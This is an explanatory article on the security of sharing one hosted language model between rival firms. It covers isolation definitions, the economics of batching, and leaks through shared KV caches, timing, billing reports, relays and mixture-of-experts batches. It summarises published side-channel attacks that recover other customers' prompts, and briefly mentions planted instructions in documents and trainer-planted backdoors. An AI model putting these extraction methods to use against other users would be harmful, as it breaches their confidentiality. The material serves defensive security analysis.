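# Sharing One Hosted Language Model Between Firms: Isolation, Security and Trust

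## How one model serves many firms

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Firms often send their requests over the internet to a company that hosts the model and serves many customers from the same copy. Rival firms can therefore have confidential documents on the same chip in the same second. Sharing hardware is common in computing, but a language model differs from a rented server because the host can train it on what customers send and then provide the trained model to other customers.

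Suppose two construction firms, Firm A and Firm B, bid against each other for the same public contracts. Both use the same model from the same company, the provider. They might share it in any of three ways.

- **Separate use.** Firm A asks the model to check a draft bid for errors while Firm B asks it to summarise a subcontract. No data should pass between them. This is the ordinary commercial case.
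- **Joint computation.** The firms consider a joint bid for a tunnel that is too big for either. They want to know whether their spare crews would cover the work, but neither will show the other its schedule. One request contains both schedules, and each firm learns only "yes" or "no".
- **Joint training.** The provider trains one model on both firms' past project costs, so that it predicts overruns better than either firm's records would allow. The drug industry already does something like this: Apheris runs networks that train protein-structure and cell models on data from across the industry, some of it proprietary.

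When firms use the model separately, any flow of information from Firm A to Firm B is a fault. Joint computation is meant to share some information, since Firm B learns something about Firm A's crews even from a "yes". Joint training leaves a lasting trace of both firms' data in the model.

### From request to answer

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, which are set during training. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. The provider loads the weights into the memory of an AI chip (a GPU) once and leaves them there. Answering requests does not change them, so the weights are identical before and after Firm A sends ten thousand drafts.

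To answer Firm A's request, the model reads the provider's instructions, Firm A's question, the draft bid and any earlier turns. All the text the model reads for a request is called the context. Software first splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about 0.75 words, according to *KV Cache Sizing*, a technical guide from the storage company MinIO.

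*GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on predicting the speed of such systems, divides what follows into two phases. During "prefill", the chip processes all the tokens of the context in parallel. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the chip stores in the KV cache. During "decode", the chip produces the answer one token at a time. At each step, it reads all the weights and the whole KV cache, and adds the new token's keys and values to the cache.

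The cache is large. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number,

where the 2 covers keys and values, and the heads are parallel sets of them within a layer. *Framing LLM Inference* works this out for a typical 70-billion-weight model (80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head, 2 bytes per number) and gets 1.34 GB for a context of 4,096 tokens. For a context of 64,000 tokens or so, about the length of a 200-page book, MinIO's figure is 20 GiB. Since the cache is a numerical rendering of Firm A's draft, it needs the same protection as the draft.

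The chip decodes a batch of requests at once, and the batch can include requests from different customers. After each token, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join, a method called continuous batching. Engines also split long contexts into chunks and process each chunk alongside other requests' decode steps. Firm A's bid and Firm B's subcontract may well go through the same step. In the basic design the two texts never mix, because the chip multiplies the same weights by a separate row of numbers for each request, and each request uses its own KV cache. Some systems reuse caches across customers to save memory, which *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) identifies as a privacy and security risk.

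Customers who want a specialised model can also share. The provider trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each customer without changing the base model. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the calculation. The chip computes xW for the whole batch together, where x is the row of numbers for one request and W is a block of shared weights. It then adds a correction, xDU, to each result, where D and U are two thin matrices from that customer's adapter. For a block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights and an adapter of rank 32 (the width of the thin matrices), D and U together hold under 1% as many numbers as W. This lets engines keep a single copy of the base model and batch requests from many customers, each with a different adapter, as Tran and Yu describe in *EpiLoRA* (2026).

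### Three routes for a firm's data

Firm A's data can reach the model through pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval. Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that pretraining data often comes from various internet sources, so it may include anything Firm A has published online, deliberately or by accident. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as Firm A's past bids, and it changes either the model's weights or an adapter. Retrieval involves no training. When a question arrives, software searches Firm A's files and copies the relevant passages into the context.

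The routes differ most in what it takes to undo them. If Firm A deletes a file from the store that retrieval searches, the next request will not contain it (caches and logs aside). Deleting a file after the model has trained on it does not change the weights. According to NIST, exact removal requires retraining the model, from scratch or from an earlier saved version, while approximate methods take less computation but give weaker guarantees. An adapter falls between the two in difficulty, because the provider can delete Firm A's whole adapter without changing anything Firm B uses.

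### Why sharing pays

Each decode step has to read every weight, which takes most of the time. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 80 GB of memory and a read speed of 3.35 TB a second. At that speed, reading 70 GB of weights takes about 21 milliseconds, so a chip serving one request produces at most 48 tokens a second. If 64 requests share a batch, the chip still reads the weights only once per step but produces a token for each request, for a total of up to about 3,000 tokens a second.

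The extra arithmetic from batching adds almost no time because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that without batching, they are idle for over 90% of each step at a target of 100 milliseconds per token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise explains that providers batch aggressively because each weight, once loaded, serves more tokens.

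The figure of 3,000 is a ceiling, and a generous one, because it ignores the KV caches. The online guide How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the fuller formula:

minimum step time = (number of requests × KV cache per request + size of weights) / reading speed.

With 64 requests of 4,096 tokens each, the caches take up 86 GB, more than the weights. Each step then takes about 47 milliseconds, and total output falls to roughly 1,400 tokens a second. That is about 29 times what one such user would get alone, compared with 64 times in the simple estimate. The caches also would not fit on the chip, because the weights leave only 10 GB free, enough for seven such requests.

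Providers get around this by spreading a model over several chips, which adds both memory and reading speed. It also adds network time between the chips and fixed delays at every step. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* includes both, but the simple estimate leaves them out. Larger batches still bring diminishing returns. For an older 13-billion-weight model on eight Google chips, *How To Scale Your Model* calculates 201 tokens a second for one request, 788 for 16 and only 964 for 240, and memory runs out soon after 16. With caches a fifth of the size, as in newer designs, 240 requests would reach 4,529 tokens a second. At around 240 requests on those chips, arithmetic replaces memory reading as the limit on speed.

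Real systems fall well short of these numbers. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single requests on an H100 and found that steps took three to four times as long as the reading speed implies. Chen's models were about a tenth of the size used here, and fixed delays weigh more on small models, so a 70 GB model would probably do better. *Inference Arithmetic*, a practitioner's talk, cites benchmarks in which a 70-billion-weight model under load reached 20–50% of the theoretical peak. How long users will wait also limits batch size, since each token takes longer in a bigger batch. Sharing still has an advantage for a firm without enough traffic to fill the batches itself, because with a private copy it would pay for the whole chip, including idle time.

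### Renting or owning

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026), a case study from the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, compares the cost of using a hosted model with that of running one in-house. It followed one developer through two 28-day periods between May and July 2026. In the first period, the developer wrote software with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which is available only through hosted services. In the second, the developer used a compressed version of GLM, an open-weight model (one that anybody may download and run), on four NVIDIA chips inside the company.

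The quality of the work was much lower in the GLM period, when repairs made up 74.9% of the developer's code changes, compared with 45.9% in the Claude period. Peng and colleagues counted each repair as 15 minutes of work by an engineer paid $35 an hour and added that cost to the bill.

| Arrangement, 28 days | Computing and operations | Repair labour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, hosted | $8,785 | $989 | $9,774 |
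| GLM, chips shared with colleagues | $3,453 | $2,406 | $5,859 |
| GLM, chips reserved for one developer | $11,645 | $2,406 | $14,051 |

The company's own hardware was 40% cheaper than the hosted model if other people used it too, and 44% more expensive if they didn't. The shared price assumes that the developer pays for 160 of the 672 hours in the period, and the hardware stays cheaper until the developer's share reaches about 405 hours. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) similarly finds that buying hardware for large open models, which it prices at $60,000 to $240,000, pays off mainly under sustained, heavy use.

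The dollar amounts deserve less weight than the ordering. The only developer was the study's first author, who knew what it was testing. The model, its compression and the surrounding software changed together, and the Claude setup processed 17 times as many tokens. A negotiated discount of about 45% on the hosted service would eliminate the saving. The hosted bill was also low because 99.3% of the input tokens came from stored KV caches, which Anthropic bills at a tenth of the normal rate. That storage matters to a user with confidential data, but without it the same work would have cost $77,059.

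A firm that runs a language model on its own chips still has to isolate its departments from one another. Peng and colleagues point out that code and requests from different departments sit together in the same GPU memory and logs, and they describe the partitions, network rules and access tokens that their company uses to separate them. For most purposes, sharing a model with colleagues is better than sharing it with rival firms, though perhaps not for a payroll department or a team working on a secret merger.

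### Who Firm A has to trust

Encryption protects Firm A's draft on its way to the provider, but the chip can only process it as plain text. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the computation requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still too immature for models of this size. Several parties usually control the machine that holds the plain text. The *Security Model* of Cohere, which sells hosted models, lists these parties for a typical service and notes that the infrastructure supplier can ordinarily "read anything in host memory".

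Computer security sorts the harm these parties could do under three headings. Confidentiality means that nobody learns Firm A's data without permission. Integrity means that the answers come from the intended model, instructions and documents, with no tampering. Availability means that the service works when Firm A needs it. NIST sorts attacks on generative AI in the same way and adds a fourth class for misuse. The table applies the three headings to Firm A. One company often fills two of the roles, as Anthropic does when it both trains and hosts Claude.

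| Party | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainer of the model | Train on Firm A's data and so expose it to other users | Plant behaviour that appears only in certain bids | Withdraw the model |
| Provider | Read or keep requests and answers | Change the hidden instructions, or substitute a cheaper model | Suspend the account, limit its use |
| Cloud operator | Read the machine's memory | Alter the serving software | Stop or restart the machine |
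| Hardware maker | Ship a chip with a hidden way to read its memory | Ship firmware that alters results | Ship faulty parts, or none |
| Other customers | Look for traces of Firm A in shared caches and timing | Plant instructions in documents that Firm A's model will read | Flood the service |

Some of these threats are unlikely. A chip maker that sabotaged its own products would risk its whole business for one builder's bid. It is more likely that an outsider would tamper with the hardware or its software on the way to the data centre, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic count such tampering among the supply-chain risks. Connecting the model to tools adds threats to every column. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) lists stolen access tokens under confidentiality, doctored tool descriptions under integrity and runaway consumption under availability.

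Protection under one heading does not carry over to the next. Cohere designed its encrypted service so that not even its own staff can read a customer's prompts, and it states plainly that whoever runs the infrastructure can still shut the service down. Other customers can hurt availability without meaning to. Bharadwaj and colleagues model the queue for prefill with a standard result,

average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

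where λ is the rate at which requests arrive, E[S²] the average of the squared processing time, and ρ the share of capacity in use. Because of the square, rare long requests dominate. If one request in a hundred takes a hundred times as long as the rest, the average wait at the same load is about fifty times what it would be if all were short. Firm B need only upload a few very large contract files on the afternoon of the deadline.

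Firm A would notice that. It might also eventually suspect a leak if Firm B kept undercutting it by one per cent. A loss of integrity is harder to spot, because a model that raises every cost estimate slightly still produces bids that look normal, and builders often lose tenders anyway.

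## What isolation between firms would mean

Firm A cannot tell from its own results whether its data has stayed private. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, made this point about any customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. If the program does its job badly, the customer can show the wrong answers when demanding compensation, but there is generally no sign if the program sends its owner the data. Any guarantee therefore has to come from how the system works, and it requires an exact statement of what the system must not do.

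### From confinement to noninterference

Lampson called the prevention of such leaks the confinement problem and listed ways a program could leak data. It can store the data until its owner next runs it, write it to a file or send it as a message. It can encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It can also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, so that another program running at the same time can read the pattern from its own delays. Lampson called a route like this, which nobody built to carry information, a covert channel. When the pattern arises without any program deliberately sending it, the route is usually called a side channel.

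A confined program, in Lampson's words, "must be memoryless", meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. It may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. Trusted programs are allowed because every program depends on an operating system, which nobody can confine in the same way. Firm A has to trust the provider's serving software for the same reason.

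Lampson doubted that anybody could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, replaced the list with a comparison. They treat a system as a machine that takes commands from many users and shows each user some output. Write down any sequence of commands, w, and cross out every command that came from a group of users, G. The group does not interfere with user u if, for every possible w,

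output to u after w = output to u after w without G's commands.

This property is noninterference. A group is isolated if it does not interfere with anyone outside it and nobody outside interferes with it. The definition covers information passed by file, bill or delay, provided the description of the machine counts all of these as output.

Language models need one change. They usually pick each word at random from a weighted list, so Firm B can send the same request twice and get different answers. The comparison then has to be between probabilities. Gray (1992) gave early definitions of this kind, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, start from the standard modern one in their machine-checked proofs about AI agents. For two firms that share a model, it becomes

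P(O_B = o | a, b) = P(O_B = o | a′, b) for every a, a′, b and o.

Here a and a′ are any two things Firm A might send, including nothing, and b is Firm B's plan for what to send, including how it reacts to the answers. O_B is everything Firm B observes, such as answers, delays, error messages and its bill. Isolation in the other direction is the same equation with the firms swapped.

The equation holds b fixed and varies only a, which matters because the two firms' requests will resemble each other anyway. Both builders read the same tender documents and buy concrete from the same suppliers. Firm B may well guess Firm A's price from the state of the market, and isolation permits this kind of ordinary competition.

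The equation also covers leaks other than direct quotations. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put a secret number in the context of eight models, with instructions never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests for it. Their answers to harmless, unrelated requests did not contain the number, but a program trained on those answers could often work it out. The program recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from the most exposed model, though it did no better than chance on two of the eight.

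The equation compares two runs of the system, so an auditor cannot confirm that it holds from a log of a single run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give that name to requirements that relate several runs to one another. The auditor has to either rerun the system with different input from Firm A, many times because of the randomness, or prove the property from the code. Such proofs exist for small systems. NICTA (2013), an Australian research organisation, proved a form of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof applies to machines with a single processor core and does not cover timing. A service that runs one model across several chips for thousands of customers is a much larger system, and timing is one of the things its customers can most easily measure.

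### Partial isolation

Exact equality is a lot to ask, so it helps to measure how far a system falls short. The usual measure is the statistical distance between what Firm B would see in the two cases:

Δ = ½ × the sum over all o of |P(o | a, b) − P(o | a′, b)|.

If a and a′ are equally likely, Firm B's best guess about which one Firm A sent is right with probability ½ + Δ/2. Under perfect isolation, Δ = 0 and this probability is ½, the same as guessing at random.

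Small distances add up over many requests. Suppose the chance that one of Firm B's requests is delayed rises from 50% to 51% whenever Firm A is working on a bid. Firm B learns almost nothing from one request, because its guess about whether Firm A is bidding is right only 50.5% of the time. Over 40,000 independent requests under the same conditions, it would expect 20,400 delays if Firm A is bidding and 20,000 if not, with random variation of about 100 either way. If it guesses that Firm A is bidding whenever it counts more than 20,200 delays, it will be right about 98% of the time. Lampson noted that a good enough encoding can send information reliably through any nonzero effect, however small.

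Repeated runs can also leak secrets through whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues prove a guarantee slightly weaker than the equation, because it lets secret data affect whether a program finishes. They show that Δ is then at most the average of the two runs' chances of never finishing, so if each hangs 2% of the time, Δ is at most 0.02. But they also describe an existing defence for AI agents in which an outer loop restarted the program after each stop, which would have let an attacker extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

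Taken strictly, the equation rules out shared queues, because if Firm A's large files make Firm B wait, O_B depends on a. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) notes that some providers sell dedicated endpoints, which give a customer exclusive use of a set of chips, while cheaper tiers expose requests to interference from other customers. A firm that reserves chips loses much of the saving from shared batches. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the cheaper option of limiting how much information a channel can carry.

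One way to do this is to require the equation only for pairs a and a′ that have the same length and are sent at the same times. This allows Firm B to learn that somebody is busy, but not what they are writing. Most firms could probably accept that, although in a market with two serious bidders, a burst of activity the night before a deadline might be enough to reveal that Firm A is going to bid.

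### Four premises for separate use

The case for safe separate use rests on four premises.

1. The weights do not depend on any customer's data.
2. No memory, cache, timing or batch effect carries over from one customer to another.
3. Firm A's text never enters Firm B's context.
4. The provider runs the software it describes and keeps no copy.

To see why isolation follows, write what Firm B observes after one request as

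O_B = F(W, C, S, R),

where W is the weights, C is the context of Firm B's request, S is the state of the shared machinery (caches, queues, the rest of the batch), and R is the random draws that pick the words. Since the provider runs the software it describes, F is the function actually in use and has no hidden inputs. Now change what Firm A sends from a to a′. By premise 1, W stays the same. By premise 2, so does every part of S that affects Firm B. By premise 3, C contains nothing of Firm A's. The random draws are fresh in both cases. None of the four inputs has changed, so the distribution of O_B has not changed either.

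That argument covers one request. Firm B's next request may depend on the previous answer, but that answer has the same distribution under a and a′, so the next request does too, and the argument applies again. Goguen and Meseguer proposed this step-by-step method, induction over commands, for verifying computer systems in general.

The derivation never uses the second half of premise 4, that the provider keeps no copy. A provider could satisfy everything else and still store every draft that Firm A submits. Firm B would see no difference, at least until someone stole the drafts or the provider trained its next model on them. Keeping no copy protects Firm A from the provider itself and from anyone who later gains access to the provider's storage. Lampson started from the danger posed by the provider, since in the confinement problem the service's owner received the leaked data, not another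 customer.

The first half of premise 4 supports the other three premises. Firm A cannot inspect the weights, the caches or Firm B's context, so without independent evidence it must rely on the provider's description of them.

Published designs tend to rely on one premise and assume the rest. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) argue that many customers can safely share one model if the surrounding software lets only authorised text into each context (premise 3). They do not analyse side channels or insiders at the operator, and they acknowledge that a model may repeat what it absorbed in pretraining whatever the software lets into the context. Their design reasonably addresses the problem they set themselves, but Firm A would need separate assurance on each of these three points.

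Premise 2 can fail even if nobody learns a secret. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one customer's failed requests could change where a gateway sent another customer's requests, because the gateway used the same record of failures for both. No text passed between the customers, but what the second observed depended on what the first had sent, which is a breach under the equation.

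### Training on customers' data harms in two directions

Suppose the provider breaks premise 1 and trains the shared model on customers' past bids. O_B now depends on a through the weights, and this can hurt either firm.

If the model has stored Firm A's labour rates, Firm B can ask what a tunnel crew costs per shift and get an answer close to Firm A's confidential figure. If Firm A has supplied bids that overstate the cost of drilling through rock, the model overstates that cost to Firm B, which then bids too high and loses the contract.

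Firm A can keep its secrets out of the weights by refusing to let the provider train on its data. The same refusal would not protect Firm B, because the model it uses would still reflect other customers' data. Firm B must either rely on the provider to check the training data or find a model that no rival had a chance to influence.

Such a model is hard to find, even if the provider never trains on customers' requests, because Firm A can publish a web page that ends up in the pretraining data. That page is public, so the weights may contain nothing confidential and still be influenced by it. Premise 1 therefore needs a stricter reading for integrity than for confidentiality. The weights must not depend on any text that a rival could have planted, however it arrived.

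### Consultants and frozen models

Firms have long shared advisers with their rivals. Goguen and Meseguer intended their definition to apply to manual systems as well, and a consultant who advises two rival firms does not meet it. Once the consultant has read Firm A's bid, the advice Firm B gets the following week may differ because of it, even if the consultant is discreet and tries to forget the bid.

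The financial industry's solution was to keep any one person from advising both. Brewer and Nash turned this practice into a mathematical rule in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). Each client's files go in a separate dataset, and the datasets of competing clients form a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may start with any client. After that, the analyst may open a new file only if it belongs to a client whose files they have already read, or to a class from which they have read nothing. An analyst who has read Firm A's files can go on to advise a bank, but not Firm B. Because access depends on what an analyst has already read, the system has to keep a record of it. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) points out that consultants have to handle clients' secrets to do their work, so the policy aims only to prevent information flows that would put a consultant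 in a conflict of interest.

Writing to files can also leak information between firms. Suppose one analyst advises Firm A and a bank, while a colleague advises Firm B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Firm A's figures into the bank's file, the colleague can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that nobody who can read one client's raw information may write to another client's file. Taken literally, the rule stops an analyst with two clients from writing to either client's file.

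They also prove that a class of competitors needs at least as many analysts as it has members. Five rival builders need five analysts, and more if several analysts choose the same builder. A frozen model, whose weights never change in use, avoids this requirement. An analyst's record of what they have seen is permanent, while a frozen model's record covers only a single request. Once the request ends and the software clears the context, the next request starts from the same weights. One model can therefore serve all five builders, in effect as a new analyst each time.

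This works only if the software around the model also retains nothing, because a service can store clients' data even when the model's weights are frozen. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) make statelessness, meaning that the model retains nothing from the data it handles, a condition for trusting a model with several parties' secrets, but they considered it only partially achievable at the time. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined a serving system in which one client could restore another's saved conversation in all 200 trials, before the model had produced a word.

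If the provider fine-tunes the shared weights on Firm A's bids, every later request uses a model trained on them. Under Brewer and Nash's rule, that model should never work for Firm B, just as an analyst who had read the bids should not. The provider can avoid this by training a separate adapter on Firm A's files and loading it only for Firm A's requests, as long as the software chooses the right adapter every time. The adapter is itself a confidential file, and it may be shared too widely even within Firm A, because anyone who can use it might extract material from a project they should not know about.

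### Results that the firms agree to share

Joint computation breaks the equation on purpose. In the tunnel example, Firm B's answer changes from "no" to "yes" if Firm A has enough spare crews. The definition has to allow for this. Let g(a, b) be the agreed result. The requirement becomes

P(O_B = o | a, b) = P(O_B = o | a′, b) whenever g(a, b) = g(a′, b).

If two of Firm A's schedules lead to the same "yes", Firm B must not be able to tell which one Firm A submitted. Goguen and Meseguer allow for such exceptions by naming a channel and requiring two groups to communicate only through it. Garby and colleagues make each exception an explicit step in the program so a reviewer can find it.

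The equation does not test whether the agreed result gives away too much. Brewer and Nash let analysts read "sanitized" information about all clients, disguised so that nobody can trace it to a company, but they warn that there must be enough data to stop readers from working backwards. Two firms are too few, because each can work out the other's figure from the average. If they agree to release only their average cost for a project and it is $4.6 million, Firm B, whose own cost was $4.4 million, knows that Firm A's was $4.8 million. Goguen and Meseguer state that their theory does not cover this kind of inference from permitted information.

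Even yes-or-no answers can reveal an exact number if the firms may ask repeatedly. Suppose Firm A has between 0 and 63 spare crews, and Firm B can change its own entry and ask again. Each answer can halve the range, so six answers give the exact number. An agreement about what to release therefore has to cover the number of questions as well as the form of the answer, and someone has to count the questions asked.

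### Monitoring for misuse

A provider may want to screen every customer's requests for fraud or attempts to build weapons. The screening software reads both builders' drafts, but this need not breach the isolation between them. If the only consequence of a flag is that the provider warns or suspends the customer who sent the request, nothing Firm B observes depends on Firm A's text.

A problem arises when the results feed into something the customers share. If the provider retrains its filter on requests it flagged, Firm A's drafts affect which of Firm B's requests the filter blocks next month. Premise 1 therefore has to cover the filter's weights as well as the main model's.

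Firm A is in a worse position with the provider. A monitor that stores flagged requests for staff to review breaks the promise to keep no copy, even if the provider discloses this. In Lampson's scheme, the monitor must be either trusted or confined. If Firm A trusts it, the firm accepts that some of the provider's employees may read a draft bid. A confined monitor would be an automatic filter that can report only "flagged" or "not flagged", so the provider learns at most one bit from each request. But the filter will sometimes be wrong, and if Firm A is suspended by mistake, whoever handles its complaint will probably ask to see the draft.

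## Leaks through shared memory, timing and batches

Premise 2, that nothing carries over from one customer to another, is most likely to fail because of prefix caching, which saves providers much computation. Many requests begin with text the model has just processed, such as a long contract, and end with a new question. The software keeps the KV cache from the earlier request and computes keys and values only for the new part. In principle this leaves the answer unchanged, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. The match has to begin at the first token, so the cache for "Check this bid" can't be reused for "Please check this bid".

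### How a quick answer gives Firm A away

Suppose the provider's chips process 10,000 tokens of context a second, and the network adds 0.2 seconds. The first word of the reply to a 5,000-token request then arrives after 0.7 seconds if none of the request is cached. If the cache already holds the first 4,750 tokens, the chips have only 250 left to process, and the first word arrives after 0.225 seconds.

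Suppose the provider keeps one cache for all its customers. Firm A starts every request with a 750-token house template and then pastes in the tender documents. Firm B has a copy of the template from an old joint bid. It sends the template, 4,000 tokens of the tunnel tender and 250 tokens of its own. If Firm A has used the template only for other projects, the cache holds only the template's 750 tokens and the reply takes 0.625 seconds. If Firm A has recently worked on the tunnel, the reply takes 0.225 seconds. The quick reply shows only that somebody sent this text, but nobody else uses the template. Only Firm B's first try is informative, because its own request also enters the cache and makes any repeat fast.

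Because the cache matches text from the start, an observer can also confirm a guess one token at a time. Suppose the cached text continues with a six-digit price, and each digit is one token. There are a million possible prices, but an observer who confirms each digit before guessing the next needs at most 10 guesses per digit, or 60 in all. Confirming a digit is difficult, though, because one more matching token saves only a ten-thousandth of a second in this example, far less than the ordinary variation in network delay.

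### Experiments and audits

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided that difficulty by watching the order of replies instead of their speed. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, processed the waiting requests with the longest cached match first. A guess with one more correct token therefore got its reply before the others. To avoid trying every word in the vocabulary, Wu and colleagues used a separate language model to propose likely continuations.

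The researchers tested the attack on their own machine, with a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model on one chip. Counting partial recoveries, they report success rates of 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's input, 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. An attacker with no prior knowledge recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions in full, but only 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from a commercial marketplace.

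The attack needed far fewer requests when the attacker knew the subject. Guessing the first piece of the word "Frankish" took 4,093 requests without background information and 24 with it. Firm B knows the trade and reads the same tenders, so it would already have useful background information. But the attack worked poorly on a busy machine. With more than about 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request a second, new requests began to push the stored text out of memory before the attacker had finished guessing. Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on a public service, where two customers' requests may go to different machines.

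In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers from the outside in September and October 2024. They timed 250 requests that should find a match in the cache and 250 that should not, using 5,000 random letters to make an accidental match practically impossible. They reported caching only if the difference in timing had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without it. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache across all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. Its chat model shared a cache only within each customer organisation.

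Gu and colleagues also tried to extend guesses token by token but could not do it reliably. A customer of those seven services could probably have confirmed that somebody had sent a text the customer already had, but could not yet have read an unknown text.

### What providers changed

After Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the fault in its search model. Version 0.9 of the open-source program vLLM, SGLang's main rival, added a field called a cache salt, according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026). The software mixes this string into the label of each stored text, so that identical texts with different salts do not match. Operators have to turn it on themselves.

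By August 2026, OpenAI kept a separate cache for each organisation, and Anthropic's own service kept one for each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that customers often lose this protection when they use a relay, a service that forwards many customers' requests under its own account. If Firm A and Firm B use the same relay, the provider may treat them as one customer with a single cache.

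An attacker can exploit this without measuring response times. Providers charge less for cached tokens and therefore report how many there were, so billing information reveals the leak, as in one of Lampson's examples from 1973. Sun and colleagues had one account send a long random text and a second account send it again. The second account's report showed 1,408 cached tokens, while an unrelated text showed none. They ran five open-source relay programs with a shared account, and all five leaked in this way with both OpenAI and Anthropic as providers. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, they found cache reads between accounts for 12 of 28 popular models. One model showed none on the route they tested, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested. On one route they repeated the test with a separate provider key for each customer, and the leak disappeared in all five trials.

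They also succeeded where Gu and colleagues could not, recovering eight unknown words in a row without an error on one commercial route. The conditions were favourable because each word was one of four known candidates, the victim was a second account of their own, and the route reported matches down to a single token. The run took 258 requests, including controls. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same method would need 98,370. Many services report cached tokens only in larger blocks, which hides most single-token gains, but a correct guess is still visible whenever it completes a block.

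Firm A's practical remedy is to buy directly from the provider or give the relay its own key. It should also read the provider's documentation, because *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mentions one commercial service whose documentation describes a cache with no separation between customer accounts.

### When the wrong cache reaches a request

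Firm B can detect a match even when the cache works as intended. Faulty software can also feed one customer's stored values into another customer's answer. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (ZDR is zero data retention, a promise to store nothing), Kang (2026) notes that research presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference identified security risks from incorrect KV-cache reuse. In Kang's example, a medical-record request leaves entries in memory that affect the next user's response, even though the program reads only valid addresses.

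*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. The serving program reserves one large region of chip memory, divides it into small blocks and keeps a table of which request uses which block. If the table is wrong, a request reads or overwrites another request's block. The address is still inside the reserved region, so the program doesn't crash and ordinary memory checkers don't detect the error. In one SGLang fault, the program released a block that the cache still listed as holding a stored opening. The next request wrote its own keys and values there, and any later request with the original opening received them.

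Cheong and colleagues collected 29 such faults from the repair histories of vLLM and SGLang, then found eight new ones. Many appeared only when several speed optimizations ran together, as they would at a large provider. Their checker caught all 37 and adds 3.0% to the time per token on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. They offer it for testing before release, but the slowdown is small enough that a provider whose customers are concerned about such faults might consider leaving it on.

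Large services often add a shared store so that a machine can fetch KV caches computed on other machines. Song and colleagues found a design fault in the software that connects each machine's serving program to this store. The serving program separates cache entries by salt and by adapter, but the connecting software may label them only by their text and basic facts about the model. All three vLLM connectors they examined dropped both the salt and the adapter. Without the salt, an observer on another machine could use timing to identify which of 100 candidate texts a victim had sent, with 93% accuracy. Heavy load on the store hid the timing signal.

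The missing adapter label can cause errors even without an attacker. Song and colleagues trained two adapters to label film reviews in opposite ways. When one adapter used keys and values computed under the other, its accuracy fell from 94% to 64%. If Firm A and Firm B had adapters with different pricing rules and pasted in the same tender, one firm's rules could influence the other's estimate, and neither would see an error message. Including the salt, the adapter and the model version in every label fixes this. In Song and colleagues' tests, this changed response times by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs. SGLang 0.5.20 already separates salted requests in the common store.

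Some newer systems reuse a stored passage wherever it occurs in a request, not only at the start. The stored values still reflect the text that came before the passage when it was first processed. *HijackKV* (2026) examines how an attacker could exploit this kind of matching to control later outputs. Exact matching from the first token is safer for rival firms.

### Requests in the same batch

A model normally processes the requests in a batch as separate rows of numbers, but in mixture-of-experts models one request can affect another. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can process from each batch. Suppose an expert has room for four tokens, and Firm B's request fills all four places. The model then skips that expert for Firm A's token or uses a less suitable one, which may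 change Firm A's answer.

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed that an attacker's requests changed the model's output on other requests in the same batch, in what they called a toy experimental setting. A provider can prevent this by giving every expert room for all the tokens that might arrive, but this takes more memory and uses the chips less evenly. An engine that never drops or diverts tokens does not have the problem.

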